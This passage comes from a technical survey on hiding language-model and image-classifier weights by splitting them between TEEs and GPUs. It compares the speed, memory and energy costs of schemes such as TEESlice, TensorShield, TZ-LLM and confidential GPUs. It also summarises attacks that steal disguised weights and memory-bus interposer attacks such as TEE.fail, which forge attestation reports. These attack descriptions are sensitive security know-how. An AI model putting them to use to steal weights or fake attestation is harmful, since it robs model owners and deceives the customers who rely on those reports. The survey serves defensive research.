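Even an infinitely fast GPU would save less than 1% of the 923 milliseconds. BERT has 12 such blocks, so at this rate the whole model would take about 11 seconds per input.

These figures come from the same Python prototype as the timings of single operations. Its TEE side ran inside Occlum, which lets ordinary programs run in an SGX enclave, and exchanged data with the GPU process through sockets, which are designed for network communication. Even if better code made transfer and recovery ten times faster, they would still take 85 milliseconds, about 14 times as long as the GPU's work. Zhou and colleagues did not time the same block entirely inside the TEE, so their figures don't show whether the split saved any time. ArrowCloak's designers made that comparison and found the split faster.

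*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) reports a similar gap between a protocol and its prototype. In a controlled test, mixing the data before sending it to the GPU and unmixing it afterwards added about 20% to the time at the best batch sizes. That test passed random data between two processes without running a language model. In the full prototype, most of the overhead came from Python, sockets, scheduling and data transfer.

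Transfers took longer for the attention half of the BERT block, although it has fewer weights. This is probably because these schemes keep softmax, the non-linear step that turns attention scores into proportions, in the TEE. With 768 tokens and 12 attention heads, there are 12 × 768 × 768 ≈ 7.1 million scores, or 28 MB in each direction at 32 bits each. Doubling the length of the text would quadruple this.

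### TEESlice on a desktop

Zhang and colleagues measured TEESlice's speed on a desktop with an SGX processor and an NVIDIA GTX 1080 GPU. The table gives speeds in images per second. For TEESlice, it shows the range over four datasets.

| Original network | All in the enclave | TEESlice | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.56 | 41.29–85.79 | 495.27 |
| ResNet18 | 7.67 | 46.63–65.24 | 288.56 |
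| VGG16 | 1.55 | 42.34–72.80 | 103.10 |

Every protected model processed more than 30 images per second, the minimum for real-time use. Their average speed-up of 18.37× over running entirely inside the enclave is less informative, because it comes mostly from VGG16, where the speed-up was 27× to 47×. TEESlice replaces VGG16 with a model built on the smaller ResNet18, which runs five times as fast as VGG16 inside the enclave even without splitting. When the original network was a ResNet18, the speed-up was roughly 6× to 8.5×.

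The private slices took 40% of the time, data transfer 36% and the backbone's non-linear steps 21%. The GPU, which did most of the arithmetic, took less than 3%.

These speeds exclude preparing the one-time pads, which takes about as much linear arithmetic as the backbone itself. If the TEE does this work, a device that processes images continuously would keep the higher speeds only until the prepared pads ran out, then slow to roughly the TEE's own speed.

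### Why a share of operations predicts delay poorly

The slices that replaced ResNet18's private layers on CIFAR100 accounted for 5.33% of the computation. Running ResNet18 takes about 130 milliseconds per image in the enclave and 3.5 on the GPU, so an estimate based on operations alone would be

0.0533 × 130 + 0.9467 × 3.5 ≈ 10 ms

At the measured speed of 46.63 images per second, each image takes 21 milliseconds, about twice the time estimated from the operation count. Transfer and non-linear steps explain the difference, because they took 57% of the time but add almost nothing to the operation count.

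The slices' share of the computation also depends on the size of the original network, as the comparison of ResNet18 with ResNet34 showed. On STL10, the slices that replaced AlexNet made up 7.12% of the computation, and the model processed 85.79 images per second. On UTKFace, the slices for VGG16 made up 0.60%, but the model processed only 42.34 images per second.

### Small inputs on a phone-class board

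Splitting a model can be slower than running all of it in the TEE. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of protecting ResNet18 on the HiKey960, a development board with a phone processor. Occlumency runs the whole model in the TEE, GroupCover disguises every linear layer and sends it to the GPU, and TensorShield protects only selected tensors.

| Image size in pixels | Occlumency | GroupCover | TensorShield |
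|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.299 s | 0.926 s | 0.124 s |
| 128 × 128 | 1.368 s | 1.083 s | 0.628 s |
| 224 × 224 | 3.821 s | Out of memory | 0.863 s |

For the smallest images, GroupCover took three times as long as the TEE alone. (Its listed phases add up to 0.972 seconds, not 0.926, but this hardly affects the comparison.) Images of 128 × 128 pixels have 16 times as many pixels, but GroupCover took only 17% longer on them than on the smallest images, while Occlumency took 4.6 times as long. Much of GroupCover's time therefore seems to be fixed overhead, which is worthwhile only when the GPU has enough work to do.

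TensorShield measures the device's speed beforehand and chooses where to run each protected tensor. With the smallest images, it kept all the protected tensors in the TEE, which avoided masking. On a Raspberry Pi 3B+, without GPU acceleration, it was still 2.11 times as fast as Occlumency on average. One possible reason is that the TEE software on that board runs only one thread at a time, while the normal world can use several.

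Reducing the number of crossings can also lower latency. *Amulet* disguises the non-linear layers as well, so that they need not run in the TEE, and reports 1.5 to 3 times lower latency than earlier partitioned designs.

### Secure memory and layers loaded one at a time

GroupCover ran out of secure memory even after Sun and colleagues enlarged it. OP-TEE, an operating system for TrustZone, usually reserves only a small amount, such as 32 MB according to *ShadowNet*. Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, explain that TrustZone can protect only unbroken blocks of physical memory, which devices typically set aside at startup. A larger reservation permanently takes memory from ordinary apps. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* points out that on microcontrollers, the hidden layers must also share secure memory with the software that runs them.

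One apparent solution is to load layers into the TEE one at a time and keep the others encrypted in ordinary storage. *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a Raspberry Pi 3 by training a small three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits, with all the computation inside the TEE. The table shows the results for batches of 100 images.

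| Arrangement | Training time | Average memory | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers in the TEE | 399.5 s | 2.69 MB | 3.25 MB |
| One layer at a time | 5,972.2 s | 1.67 MB | 4.51 MB |

Loading the layers separately made training 15 times slower and increased peak memory. Moving the whole network from the normal world into the TEE added only 13% to training time.

Peak memory use rose because the program copies each layer into a temporary buffer when loading or saving it, which briefly doubles the space the layer takes up. The network was also a poor candidate for splitting, since its first layer holds 95% of the weights and removing the other two frees almost no memory. A deep network with layers of similar size should benefit more.

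Switching between the normal world and the TEE probably explains little of the delay. *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* (2019) reports 110 microseconds to enter the TEE and 47 to return. At that speed, it would take more than 100,000 round trips to account for the 18.6 seconds per batch added by loading layers separately. Liu and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was saving layers, because each save deletes the stored copy and creates a new one.

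Inference never changes the weights, so it needs only the much faster loading step, and the fifteenfold slowdown does not apply. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) estimated an overhead of about 4× for inference with an 11-layer digit classifier that normally takes 8.23 milliseconds. The paper measured 75.1 microseconds per switch, so two switches per layer would take only 1.7 milliseconds in total. Most of the estimated overhead must therefore come from decrypting the layers.

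### Energy

The energy for one inference is the device's average power multiplied by the inference time. Running a model in TrustZone barely changes the power. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) reports that moving an image classifier from the normal world to the TEE on one small device raised average power by 0.6% and energy per image by 7.5%. Mo and colleagues found that protecting only the last layer increased power consumption by 3%.

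A split model's energy use depends mostly on how long the model runs and on which processor. Sun and colleagues used a power meter on the HiKey960 and found that TensorShield used 7% more energy than an unprotected model running on the GPU, but 37% less than one running on the main processor. On the Raspberry Pi, it used 61% more than the unprotected model. These tests all used image classifiers, and nobody seems to have published comparable figures for a split language model.

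### Prompts and replies

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates its reply one token at a time (decoding). In *EdgePace* (2026), an unprotected Qwen3-8B running on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer with its own GPU, took 0.62 seconds to process 512 prompt tokens and 5.12 seconds to generate 128 more, or about 820 and 25 tokens per second. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) found that prefill time on the Jetson Orin was a quadratic function of the prompt's length, while decoding time grew almost in proportion to the reply's length.

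An accelerator speeds up prompt processing much more than generation. On Wang and colleagues' board, the NPU made prompt processing 12.5 times faster but generation only 1.3 times faster. Each new token uses every weight once, so generation speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory.

A split can therefore save little time during generation. A 1.3× speed-up reduces the time per token by 23%, so if masking, transfer and recovery add back more than that, running the whole model on the main processor inside the TEE would be faster, provided it fits. A more powerful GPU could save more time.

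Interrupting the accelerator also adds time, even without any protection. *EdgePace* cuts the model into pieces so that the device can schedule other work between them. On the smaller Jetson Orin Nano with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this increased prompt time by 32% (0.11 seconds) and generation time by 3% (0.20 seconds, or 1.6 milliseconds per generated token). On the more powerful Jetson Thor with Qwen3-8B, total time rose by less than 0.5%.

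Memory use also grows with the conversation. A transformer stores two vectors per layer, called the key and the value, for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For Llama-3-8B, this attention cache takes 128 KB per token at 16 bits per number, or about 67 MB for 512 tokens. A TEE with 16 MB could hold the cache for only about 128 tokens, even if it held nothing else.

Keeping the cache in ordinary memory would avoid this limit but let the attacker read it. Keys and values are linear functions of a layer's input, so an attacker who could also read that input could solve for the weights that connect them. Encrypting the cache would prevent this, but if the TEE then computed attention itself, it would have to read back all 67 MB for every new token. That would take 67 milliseconds at the 1 GB per second that CoreGuard assumes for TrustZone.

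Generation speeds for split language models have been measured on computers with powerful GPUs, but apparently not on phones. Systems such as TZ-LLM and *FlexServe* (2026) have been timed on mobile hardware, but they protect the whole model.

### Estimating the delay before building

A designer can get a rough estimate by adding up the separate delays:

total ≈ accelerator time + crossings × switch time + bytes / transfer speed + protected operations / TEE speed + mask preparation

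For example, TransLinkGuard with Llama-3-8B calls the TEE twice in each of 31 layers. The table assumes 157 microseconds per call, transfers at 1 GB per second and a billion operations per second in the TEE. For mask preparation, it uses the 0.23 milliseconds per layer that Saini, Jiang and Liu measured with ten stored masks in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

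| What to count | Amount | One generated token | A 128-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 62 visits | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Bytes | 5 MB per token | 5 ms | 640 ms |
| Protected operations | About 0.9 million per token | 1 ms | 120 ms |
| Stored masks | 31 combinations per token | 7 ms | 910 ms |
| Added delay | | 23 ms | 1.7 s |

Processing the prompt takes no more crossings than generating a single token, because all its tokens cross together, but the other delays grow with its length. Faster world switches would therefore speed up the reply but barely affect prompt processing.

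The masks also have to fit in the TEE's memory. Ten per layer take about 22 MB, which is too much for a 16 MB TEE and leaves little room in a 32 MB one. Storing masks also lets an attacker recover the secret order, but generating fresh ones would raise the added delay from 23 milliseconds to about 2.2 seconds per token.

Saini, Jiang and Liu's measurements provide a check on the method, although they come from an SGX machine and the table combines figures from several devices. Protection cut the speed from 240 to 18 tokens per second, adding about 51 milliseconds per token, and the first word after a 128-token prompt took 3.61 seconds. Both times are roughly twice the estimates, probably because the formula leaves out steps such as copying data within the TEE and restarting the GPU after each interruption.

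A designer would be sensible to double such an estimate, then compare it with the time for running the whole model inside the TEE. The designer should do this separately for the prompt and the reply, since a split may save time on one but lose it on the other.

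## Whether partitioning can protect large language models and frontier weights

A fast split is useful only if it also keeps the weights secret, and most of the evidence on secrecy comes from small models. Zhou and colleagues tried Collapse, their attack on disguised weights, on models no larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports an attack on reused masks in models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, which has about 270 times as many weights.

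### How the attacks grow with the model

The attack on reused masks works at that size because it solves equations and needs no training. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-405B, the masked activation becomes 3.7 times wider and the time to attack one layer grows 16-fold, slightly faster than the square of the width. At this rate, attacking all 126 layers of the larger model would take about nine days. The attack needs no public checkpoint, so it should work just as well on a model whose owner has never published anything, provided the TEE reuses its masks.

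Attacks that compare disguised columns with a public checkpoint seem to be untested on models this large, but size alone seems unlikely to stop them. Two unrelated columns of *d* random numbers have a typical cosine of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.036 for BERT's 768 entries and 0.008 for 16,384 entries. The correct match should therefore stand out more in a wider layer, although real columns are not random. Collapse's search for matching groups of columns might become slow, but its designers have not measured this.

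### What a classification score misses

Zhou and colleagues scored their stolen copies on tasks such as deciding whether a sentence is positive. Someone who stole a general-purpose model would want the copy to write software, follow long arguments and learn new tasks, and small errors matter much more in that work.

If a reply takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 61% of its replies, while one that is right 99% of the time completes fewer than 1%. With the same error rates on a classification test, the two models would score less than one percentage point apart. A high classification score can therefore exaggerate how much general ability the thief has stolen.

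A low score can also mislead, because one badly rebuilt layer may make a copy produce nonsense even though the other layers contain nearly everything the owner paid for. A rival company could spend millions of dollars repairing a copy that an attacker with a few hundred labelled sentences may be unable to fix.

A better test for a large model would measure how much computation the exposed weights save an attacker. Researchers would train two models on the same answers from the victim model, one starting from the exposed weights and the other from the best openly available model. They would then compare how much computation each needed to reach the same performance on a broad set of tasks. The SOLID experiments on Llama2-70B used a broad set of benchmarks, but the attacker had only 51,000 answers, and the experiments included no open model for comparison.

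### No public checkpoint, and no public backbone

The owner of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) may have trained the base weights itself and never released them. An attacker then has no public checkpoint to match the disguised columns against.

This helps the company, but the advantage may not last. If the company later releases its base model, or someone leaks it, the attacker can use it against every product the company fine-tuned from it, including those whose disguised weights the attacker copied years earlier.

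The lack of a public checkpoint also rules out the strongest defence, since TEESlice and hidden adapters need a backbone that is already public. The company could build on somebody else's open model, but its private additions would have to supply the whole difference in ability between that model and a frontier one, and nobody has shown that small additions can do this.

### Five percent of a trillion weights

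Take a model with a trillion weights, each stored in four bits, or half a byte. The whole model takes up 500 GB. If the owner hides 5% of it,

0.05 × 1 trillion = 50 billion weights

50 billion × 0.5 bytes = 25 GB

TrustZone systems typically have 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The hidden part alone would need nearly 800 times 32 MB, which is more than the 24 GB that Wang and colleagues, who built TZ-LLM, give as the most total memory in an ordinary smartphone.

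The 5% figure is also optimistic, because it is roughly the share of the computation that TEESlice hid in image classifiers, and TEESlice had a public backbone. With the older rules for choosing layers, defenders had to hide 82% to 95% of the computation. If the same shares applied to the weights, the TEE would have to hold 410 to 475 GB. SOLID, however, hid only two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers, and the same fraction of a trillion-weight model would be 12.5 GB.

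A model of this size therefore belongs on a server, however it is partitioned. Some customers would want the model on their own premises. Saini, Jiang and Liu mention companies that will not send sensitive data to an outside provider, for legal or competitive reasons.

A server's TEE can hold 25 GB of hidden weights, but the main processor would have to do the computation that uses them. If it read memory at an assumed 300 GB per second and needed every hidden weight for each token, reading them would take 83 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 12 tokens per second. A mixture-of-experts model would be faster because it uses only some of its weights for each token. But an owner who can choose the server can choose one whose GPUs are also inside the protected area, so that no weights need to be exposed.

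### Giving a phone's TEE the neural processor

On phones, ASGARD and TZ-LLM both keep the entire model inside a TEE and let it use the NPU.

ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine instead of TrustZone. It builds on pKVM, an Android technology in which a small trusted program, the hypervisor, controls which memory the operating system and each virtual machine can reach. When the protected machine needs the NPU, the hypervisor gives it sole access to the chip's control registers. The hypervisor also sets the memory controls for every device so that only the NPU can read the protected machine's memory. Before returning the NPU to the ordinary system, the hypervisor resets it to erase leftover data. The protected machine can use the manufacturer's NPU driver unchanged.

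Moon and colleagues found that MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, ran 2% slower in ASGARD than without protection, and 4.3 times as fast as under a simulated version of ShadowNet. Even when they excluded the time ShadowNet spends disguising data, ASGARD was 1.43 times as fast, because ShadowNet splits the model and execution has to keep switching between the TEE and the normal world.

ASGARD is also interrupted whenever the NPU reaches an operation it does not support, because the NPU then sends a signal that passes through the ordinary operating system. Moon and colleagues rearranged the computation to group these operations together. For a small text generator, this cut the number of exits from the TEE from 38 to 20 and the added time from 34% to 3%. Across six models, the final results ranged from 1.4% faster to 6.1% slower than running without protection. But all six models were tiny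 by current standards, with the largest needing about 55 MB, and the text generator produced only a single token.

TZ-LLM provides better evidence about language models, with tests on models of 1.1 to 8 billion weights. It enlarges the secure memory only when inference begins, so loading Llama-3-8B from scratch would add 11.6 seconds before the first token. To reduce this delay, TZ-LLM loads the weights in the order the computation uses them, fetching and decrypting later layers while the NPU runs earlier ones.

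TZ-LLM took 5% to 28% longer on average to produce its first token than an unprotected model that also had to load from storage, and it generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it could take about 8.5 times as long to produce the first token, though only 13% to 19% longer for 512-token prompts. Keeping some of the weights in secure memory between requests reduces the delay.

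ASGARD and TZ-LLM both change software beneath the app, so a company that only writes apps would need the phone maker's help to use either. Neither system encrypts memory. Arm's planned Confidential Compute Architecture would encrypt it, but Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no hardware with this feature was available.

### Confidential GPUs on a server

On a server, Intel's TDX can protect a whole virtual machine, and recent NVIDIA GPUs can extend that protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts the link between the processor and the GPU. On the newest systems, it also encrypts the links between GPUs. The model's owner checks signed reports from both the processor and the GPU before releasing any secrets.

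*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how much confidential computing slows a server with eight B200 GPUs. A 229-billion-weight model ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%, because the GPUs exchange much more encrypted data during training.

These figures depend on careful tuning. With standard software, the loss was 30% to 40%, mainly because every command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A simulated step of text generation with about 181 commands took 2.41 times as long in that mode. When the processor recorded the whole step beforehand and sent it as a single batch, the step took 1.04 times as long. A split that returns to the TEE at every layer could not send the whole step in a single batch.

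An older GPU with less tuning gave worse results. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two language models on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. Protection reduced total throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%. Wang, Waqas and Smith report these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they calculated them as percentages of the slower, protected speed. The first token took 22% and 28% longer. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests than it could handle without protection.

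Memory is much less of an obstacle here. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so three could hold the trillion-weight model at four bits per weight, and eight would leave plenty of room for conversations. The largest model Asad and Grunseid list in their tests has 397 billion weights.

Neither study tested security. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, assume the security guarantee holds. Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their machine with Secure Boot turned off, so they measured the speed of a system that was not fully secured.

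### Reading the memory bus

Owners who run their weights on confidential GPUs depend on the TEE to protect them. In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server TEEs, each using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Memory type | Protection it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Records encrypted data | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
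| Battering RAM | Redirects memory addresses to read and change data | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV |
| TEE.fail | Records encrypted data | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The equipment for these attacks is cheap. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack's module costs under 50 euros. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026) that TEE.fail needs less than $1,000 of equipment, and that hobbyists could build the setup from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier estimate for such a setup was $170,000.

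TEE.fail works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can build a dictionary of known values and their ciphertexts, then recognise those values when they appear again without breaking the encryption.

Suppose a TEE signs a message using a secret 256-bit number, which it reads four bits at a time. For each group of four bits, it looks up one of 16 precomputed values in memory. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertexts of all 16 values can see which one the TEE fetches, and so learns those four bits. After 64 lookups, they know all 256 bits and can calculate the signing key from the number and the signature.

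Chuang and colleagues used this approach on a machine with all its security updates to steal the key that an Intel processor uses to attest to its TEE. They could then sign false reports that ordinary software was running inside a TEE. They also presented an NVIDIA confidential-computing report from a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model service that passed the checks without any protection.

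For a company that sends its model to customers, a false attestation report is as bad as a successful attack on the GPU. The company would check the report, believe it was talking to a genuine TEE and send the decryption key. The thief would then have the full weights without attacking the GPU.

### When the attacker owns the machine

The chip makers do not regard these attacks as product failures. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel has also told the researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption on current processors.

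That position makes sense for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the hardware. But even there, brief access may be enough. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers suggested that a rogue employee, a technician or someone tampering with memory modules in transit could carry out the attack.

A customer who owns the server has unlimited time with it. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but the standard attacker on a partitioned model already has that control. Chuang and colleagues say that some services now check whether a processor is in a trusted data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure locations. Such checks can protect a model in somebody else's cloud, but not one that has to run on a server the thief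 owns.

Partitioning does not solve this problem if the hidden part is in the same TEE. TEESlice's private slices, ArrowCloak's keys and TransLinkGuard's secret orders are all small, and an attacker who steals them can combine them with the exposed weights to get the complete model. Keeping the hidden part on the owner's server prevents this attack but brings back the network delay.

These attacks target server memory, so phones need separate tests. TrustZone does not require encrypted memory, and if a phone's memory is unencrypted, an attacker who tapped it would not need a dictionary. The connections may be harder to reach, though, because many phones stack the memory directly on top of the processor.

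### Evidence of use

No commercial deployment of a partitioning scheme appears to be documented. Moon and colleagues state that TrustZone-based protections for on-device models "have not seen adoption in practice". They blame TrustZone's small secure memory, the lack of access to accelerators and the difficulty of running manufacturers' drivers inside it. In their 2026 survey of AI on phones, Huang and colleagues describe existing defences as partial, with drawbacks in security, speed and ease of deployment.

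Companies sell and use TEEs that enclose the whole workload. Google Cloud rents out virtual machines with TDX and a confidential H100, and Chuang and colleagues attacked applications built with dstack, a tool for running ordinary software in TDX. These examples show that the technology is practical enough to sell, but they are not evidence that anyone trusts it to hold frontier weights on a customer's premises.

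### Making theft more expensive

Partitioning can still be worthwhile because it makes a model harder to steal. Someone who wants an unprotected model only has to copy a file or dump the phone's memory. To steal a split model, they have to understand the design, collect data at the boundary and perhaps write a new attack. That may take more effort than training a similar model, especially if the product is a small classifier that the owner will replace within a year. A company with a modest model and ordinary competitors could reasonably decide that this is enough protection.

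The cost of an attack is less of a deterrent when the model is very valuable. A cost of $50,000 would deter a thief who expects to save $10,000, but not one who expects to save $100 million. If the model is on a million devices, the owner also has to deter the most capable of a million possible attackers, because one successful thief can publish the weights.

The first attack on a scheme may take months of research, but later attacks can reuse the first one's code. ArrowCloak was published in 2025 as a defence against the best attack then known. By August 2026, another team could rebuild a protected BERT model in less than 12 seconds.

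An update can change the keys on the device, but it cannot take back disguised weights that an attacker has already copied. The attacker can keep the copy until someone finds a better attack. The disguise therefore has to resist attack for as long as the model remains valuable, and the disguises that researchers have seriously attacked have failed much sooner.
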